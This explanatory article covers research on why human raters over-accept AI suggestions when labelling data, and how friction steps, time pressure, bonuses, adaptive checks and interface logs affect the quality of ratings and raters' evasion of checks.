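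The calculation assumes that raters make independent mistakes, which overstates the benefit of second opinions. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, when one person had disagreed with a wrong AI answer, a second person was right only 47% of the time. If unassisted raters did that badly on all the model's errors, second opinions on every item would remove 26 mistakes instead of 42, and the cost per mistake removed would rise from about $10 to $17.

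A project that shows verdicts immediately should not limit second opinions to items where the first rater disagreed with the model, because the second rater would then never see the errors the first rater accepted. Choosing items by the model's confidence, or at random, avoids this.

The number of raters per item also depends on what the labels are for. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes a simulation by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology that tested thousands of ways to divide a rating budget. Many items with a few raters each worked best for scoring a model against the majority label, but capturing the range of human opinion generally took more than ten raters per item. On a subjective task, a second rater's disagreement may therefore be information about how people differ, which a tie-break would discard.

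### Who pays for the extra time

If raters earn a fixed amount per item, friction lowers their hourly pay. A rater who gets $0.33 for a one-minute item earns about $20 an hour. If friction adds 20 seconds per item, that falls to about $15. The project would have to raise the payment to $0.44 per item to keep hourly pay the same. Otherwise, raters have a new reason to get through the added step as fast as they can.

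Friction may cause some raters to quit. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, claims in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* that users typically abandon systems that make them think hard, though he expects professionals in high-stakes fields to be more patient. The article includes no dropout figures, and raters who need the income may be less likely to quit than consumers who can close an app.

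Dropout can also make friction look better than it is if the least patient raters quit only in the group with the check. The designer should report how many raters left each group and include the ratings they completed before leaving.

### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

The friction described so far applies to every item or makes acceptance harder. Many interfaces unintentionally make rejection harder instead, because a rater who rejects a suggestion has to supply the right answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 2,784 US raters from Prolific.

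The raters checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. On each screen, they saw a table and a suggested value, described as coming from an AI, and had to say whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, basing the errors on ones that language models had made on the same kind of task. Experts had already determined the correct values.

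Each rater judged suggestions for ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect, depending on the rater's group, and the researchers scored only the other seven, four of which were incorrect. Half the raters had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the other half only had to mark it incorrect. Half the raters could also win a bonus.

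Raters who had to type a correction accepted more of the wrong suggestions, as the researchers had predicted, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for raters who did not have to correct anything. The abstract includes the extra accepted errors but not the accuracy results. In a second analysis that adjusted for raters' characteristics, the fall in rejections was significant but the difference in accuracy was not.

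The invented check had the opposite effect, preventing accepted errors but adding wrong rejections. Here, accuracy rose by 2 points even though raters accepted more errors, so wrong rejections must have fallen by about 5 points or more. This happened even though most of the scored suggestions were wrong. With a model that is usually right, the same requirement might raise total accuracy further while letting more of the model's errors into the dataset. A team that mainly wants to keep those errors out should avoid the requirement.

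Beck and colleagues suggest splitting the work so that one group judges suggestions and another corrects the ones the first group flags. The first group then has no reason to prefer either answer, but the project has to pay for a second reading of each flagged table. A designer could instead make accepting a suggestion take about as much effort as correcting it, for example by having raters click the table cell that contains the suggested number. Beck and colleagues did not test either arrangement.

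### What the bonus and the early errors did

The bonus had no meaningful effect on any measure. It offered the most accurate 10% of raters £0.75 on top of £1.95 for the task, so an average rater could expect about 7.5 pence, or roughly a penny per scored table. The researchers acknowledge that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, so the result is weak evidence against bonuses large enough to cover the time spent checking.

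They also suggest that raters were already trying hard and that the task itself limited them. Raters caught 82% of errors that misspelled a number, about 77% of those that used a value from the wrong year or category, and 31% of those that required understanding the definitions on the screen. On one table with a correct suggestion, only 21% of raters recognised it as correct, because that required knowledge of two accounting methods, which neither a delay nor a bonus supplies.

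In Beck and colleagues' study, starting with three wrong suggestions did not make raters more careful later. In Reichenbach and colleagues' study, which used a simulated spacecraft, an early failure did seem to reduce later over-acceptance. One possible reason for the difference is that some of Beck and colleagues' raters never noticed the early errors. A designer who wants raters to learn from a failure should probably point it out.

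### Disliking, ignoring, bypassing and disabling

Papers often describe all resistance to friction as unpopularity, but raters can resist in ways that have very different effects on the labels.

| Resistance | Example | Evidence among paid raters or study participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disliking | A rater complains about the step but does it properly | Mixed. In the meal experiment, people found forcing more complex but did not like it significantly less |
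| Ignoring | A rater waits for the timer to end without reading | Indirect. Some students supervising the simulated spacecraft opened the right information without taking it in |
| Bypassing | A rater picks whichever answer avoids the extra work | Direct. Beck and colleagues' raters rejected less when rejection took more work |
| Disabling | A rater skips an optional step or turns it off | Very little. Almost nobody skipped an optional first answer in a short experiment |

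A rater who resents a check may still do it well, so dislike is the least harmful form of resistance. Ignoring or bypassing the check is worse because the project keeps paying for a step that no longer works.

Raters can bypass friction without deciding to cheat. A rater who is unsure about a figure may lean toward "correct" because "incorrect" leads to another task. Survey researchers have long known that people learn which answers trigger follow-up questions and start avoiding those answers. Beck and colleagues based their prediction on that work.

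### Placeholders and clicking through

In an answer-first interface, raters can most easily get around the step by entering any answer and waiting for the verdict. These placeholders should be less accurate than real attempts, so low accuracy in first answers can be evidence of them. In the puzzle experiment by Hussein Keke and colleagues, random placeholders would have been right about 20% of the time, but participants' first answers were right 38% of the time. Most participants seem to have tried, although with only 39 people in the group, a sizeable minority of placeholders could have gone unnoticed.

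Raters may also click "correct" on everything. Beck and colleagues think few of their raters did this, since accuracy varied greatly between tables and some raters wrote that they found the work motivating. But a careful majority would produce that variation even if a minority clicked "correct" every time. The researchers also repeated their analysis of the early errors without people who had given the same answer to all ten tables, and the main findings did not change.

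However, the task had only ten tables. Beck and colleagues note that fatigue might not have had time to appear and that typing corrections could seem more burdensome later in a long batch. Raters on a real project may judge several hundred items in a week, so the project should compare their behaviour at the start and end of that week.

### Having a chatbot do the rating

A rater who works from home can paste an item into an outside chatbot and submit its answer. This defeats most forms of friction, because the chatbot can supply the first answer, fill in the reason box and respond to a question about what the model assumed. Copying and pasting may also take less time than the forced wait.

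Chatbot use particularly distorts the unassisted baseline. Suppose that, on items where the model's suggestion is wrong, people working alone make errors 45% of the time and people who see the suggestion make errors 70% of the time, an excess of 25 points. Now suppose a third of the unassisted group secretly takes its answers from a chatbot that makes the same mistakes as the model on 90% of these items. The group's error rate rises to 60%, and the measured excess shrinks to 10 points. The designer would conclude that the interface causes much less over-acceptance than it does.

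The rate of chatbot use probably depends on the task, the pay and the pool of raters, so each project needs its own estimate. A project can have a small group of raters work under supervision without outside tools, then compare their answers with those of similar raters working from home. If the home group agrees with the hidden verdict far more often, some of its members may be using a chatbot. It may also help to ask raters privately and promise that their answer won't affect their pay, but some won't admit to using one.

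### When people may skip the step

Optional friction sometimes works. The 39 people in Hussein Keke and colleagues' answer-first group each had two chances to skip giving a first answer, and they used only one of those 78 chances.

The researchers recommend an opt-out for this reason, since it preserves choice and seems to have little downside. But two brain teasers take little effort and are more enjoyable than most rating work. A person who attempts both might start opting out by the fiftieth fact-check. The researchers also excluded 17 of their 150 recruits because their reports of using ChatGPT did not match their recorded prompts, so the rest may have been more conscientious than an ordinary pool.

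A project can let raters skip the step and record how often they do. If they almost never skip it, making it compulsory would gain little. If they skip it more often as the weeks pass, the record shows when they stopped finding it worthwhile. A compulsory step would hide this change because raters would enter placeholders instead of skipping.

### Professionals who override warnings

Chappidi and colleagues describe a related problem, alert fatigue among physicians. But a prescription warning challenges a decision the doctor has already made, whereas a rater may still be undecided.

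Override rates have the same weakness as overall agreement rates. If 90 out of 100 warnings don't apply to the patient, a doctor who overrides 90 may have made no mistakes or may have dismissed all ten that did apply. Similarly, knowing that raters dismissed a "check the source" message 80% of the time is of little use until the designer separates out the items where the source contradicted the verdict.

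Experienced people can distrust the model as well as resist the friction. Communications of the ACM mentions research led by Susanne Gaube of University College London in which users highly experienced in a field sometimes distrusted AI outputs too much. For them, an extra step that encourages doubt could worsen under-acceptance.

### When deadlines leave no time to check

Raters can only take a check seriously if they have time for it. Some of Google's contract raters had as little as three minutes to audit an answer, according to documents seen by Bloomberg and described in OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked, underpaid*. Raters in Jain and colleagues' experiment spent about four minutes on each fact-check when they could see the assistant's evidence. With a three-minute limit, a 30-second wait would take up a sixth of the time, and many raters would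 have to skip part of the research.

The instructions can also tell raters that they don't need to check thoroughly. When Google's chatbot was still called Bard, guidelines told some raters to rely on what they knew or a quick web search, and added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that one training example involved dosage advice for a blood pressure drug. Adding a forced check to such a task would contradict the instructions, and raters would have to guess which one the employer wanted them to follow.

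These reports describe work from several years ago, and the articles repeat another outlet's reporting, so they don't show what raters face now. But experimental evidence suggests that time limits affect over-acceptance. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by following logical rules. One group saw the AI's recommendation immediately, another saw it after giving their own answer, a third saw no AI recommendation, and a fourth got a random mix of these three conditions.

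In the larger of two experiments, with 316 participants, people under time pressure relied more on wrong recommendations when these appeared immediately than in the other conditions. The researchers did not find this pattern without time pressure. An earlier experiment with 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. After participants had worked with the timer, they behaved about the same without it. If raters form similar habits, relaxing a tight quota may not restore careful checking straight away.

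Employers can also stop raters from honestly declining items they lack the expertise to judge. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report on guidance for contractors who rated Gemini's answers. The earlier guidance was to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. The new guidance allegedly prohibited this and required them to rate the parts they understood and note their lack of knowledge.

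Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that individual ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. That is a fair reason to keep a non-expert on some prompts. But a rater who is judging facts, can see the model's verdict, and can't skip or answer "cannot tell" has little choice except to guess or agree. The notes would help only if someone reads them and excludes those ratings from any measure of accuracy.

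### Friction on some items only

Adding friction to only some items reduces the burden on raters, but it may also change how they treat the other items. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 100 US participants from Prolific. Each participant answered 60 multiple-choice questions about foreign policy, elementary mathematics, computer science and biology, and could click a button to see a language model's answer.

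Participants first took a quiz with five questions per topic. In the friction group, anyone who scored better than the model on a topic had to click a second button to see its answers on that topic. The button came with a reminder of how often the model was right and how often the participant was likely to be. (The formula printed in the paper has this comparison the wrong way round, so a designer should follow the written description.)

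People in the friction group looked at the model's answers significantly less often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Collins and colleagues interpret this as less over-reliance. But they did not collect participants' own answers first, so they could not tell whether someone who looked needed the help or was only checking. Some participants said they clicked to see the model's answer out of curiosity. The friction changed behaviour, but the experiment showed no measured benefit for a project that wants accurate labels.

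The most useful result for a designer is that participants in the friction group looked at fewer of the model's biology answers than the control group did, even though nobody scored well enough in biology to receive the second button. The reminders had told these participants that the model was worse than they were on other subjects, and by the end they tended to rate it lower on every topic. They may have applied a justified doubt about mathematics to biology, where the model was better than they were.

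Swaroop and colleagues found a spillover in the other direction. Without time pressure, people who saw immediate recommendations on only some puzzles relied on the wrong ones more than people who saw them on every puzzle. This effect, which earlier researchers had called a scarcity effect, was not significant under time pressure. The results of the two experiments may differ because people in the alien task did not get repeated reminders that the AI was weaker than they were. Both results are reasons to keep measuring errors on the items without friction.

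Like any short test of skill, the quiz was also unreliable. Someone who is right 60% of the time will get at least four out of five questions right about a third of the time. If the model is right 70% of the time, the interface would wrongly rate a third of such people as better than the model. Gold items from earlier batches would give a more reliable estimate with no extra work.

### Adapting friction to the rater

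Some people accept wrong suggestions much more often than others, so a project could save time by adding friction only for those people. In both of Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, how much a person over-relied in the first half predicted how much they would in the second. Looking back at data from people who had seen a mix of designs, the researchers found that those who rarely over-relied were more accurate than both the AI alone and people working without it. Those who often over-relied were not, but their accuracy could improve when they had to answer before seeing the recommendation.

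This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not test whether assigning friction according to each person's behaviour helped. Communications of the ACM also mentions a system from the group at Harvard that asked users questions to gauge how much they would rely on the AI and intervened more where needed, but it gives no results for the system.

Other adaptive systems withhold the AI's advice instead of adding friction. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Noti and Chen, who trained a program to show recommendations only when the AI was more likely to be right than the person. This raised accuracy at predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Ma and colleagues found something similar for predictions of income. These systems need a good estimate of where the AI and the person are each likely to be wrong, which a new rating project won't have.

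Estimates for individual raters are noisy. Participants in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) saw 30 problems each, and in some conditions the AI was right 71% of the time. Each person in those conditions saw about nine wrong suggestions, and fewer remain once the researchers leave out cases where the person had already chosen the same answer. As with gold items, a project should combine results from several batches before deciding who gets friction, and check again later.

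Raters' attitudes to AI are a quicker but weaker guide to how they will handle suggestions. About half of Beck and colleagues' raters had answered six questions about AI a week or more before the task. Those with favourable views accepted more of the wrong suggestions and were less accurate, while sceptical raters caught more errors but rejected more correct suggestions. Most of the scored suggestions were wrong, which gave the sceptics an advantage they might lose with a better model. Hiring only sceptics could reduce the number of wrong suggestions accepted but increase the number of correct ones rejected.

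Raters may also learn to avoid an adaptive check. If rejecting a few suggestions makes the check disappear, someone who wants to work faster can reject a few at random. Scoring correct gold items alongside planted errors makes this harder, as it does with bonuses.

None of the studies cited here tested these adaptive designs in a live rating project. Collins and colleagues used exam questions, and Swaroop and colleagues used puzzles. Jain and colleagues came closer to production work by testing confidence routing on sentences that Gemini had written for real users, but their raters were still taking part in a study.

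### Using logs to find evasion

An interface can record times, clicks and changed answers without adding work for raters. Each can suggest evasion, but honest raters sometimes produce the same patterns.

| Pattern in the log | Possible evasion | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same first answer on nearly every item | Placeholders | Most items in the batch have the same answer |
| Submission as soon as a timer ends | Waiting without reading | The rater had already finished checking |
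| Long reasons pasted in at once | Text from a chatbot | The rater writes in another program |
| First answers that nearly always match the hidden verdict | Copying from a similar model | A skilled rater and an accurate model |
| Rejections that fall after corrections become compulsory | Avoiding extra work | More care before rejecting |

Time spent is a weak signal of rating quality. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the total time a rater spent had almost no correlation with accuracy. Raters also spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), and about as long on items they misjudged as on those they got right. After adjustment for other characteristics, slower raters accepted fewer errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. A minimum time per item would therefore catch only the fastest clickers, and the others could leave the page open while doing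 something else.

Randomising the order of the answer options makes placeholder answers easier to spot, because a rater who always clicks the top button will then give varying labels unrelated to the items. To look for chatbot use, the designer can include a few gold items that popular chatbots get wrong in the same way but unassisted people rarely do. A rater who gives the chatbots' wrong answer on several of these items, before any suggestion appears, has probably copied it. One match could be a coincidence, so the project should talk to the rater before withholding pay, and ask whether the deadline left enough time to do the work unaided.
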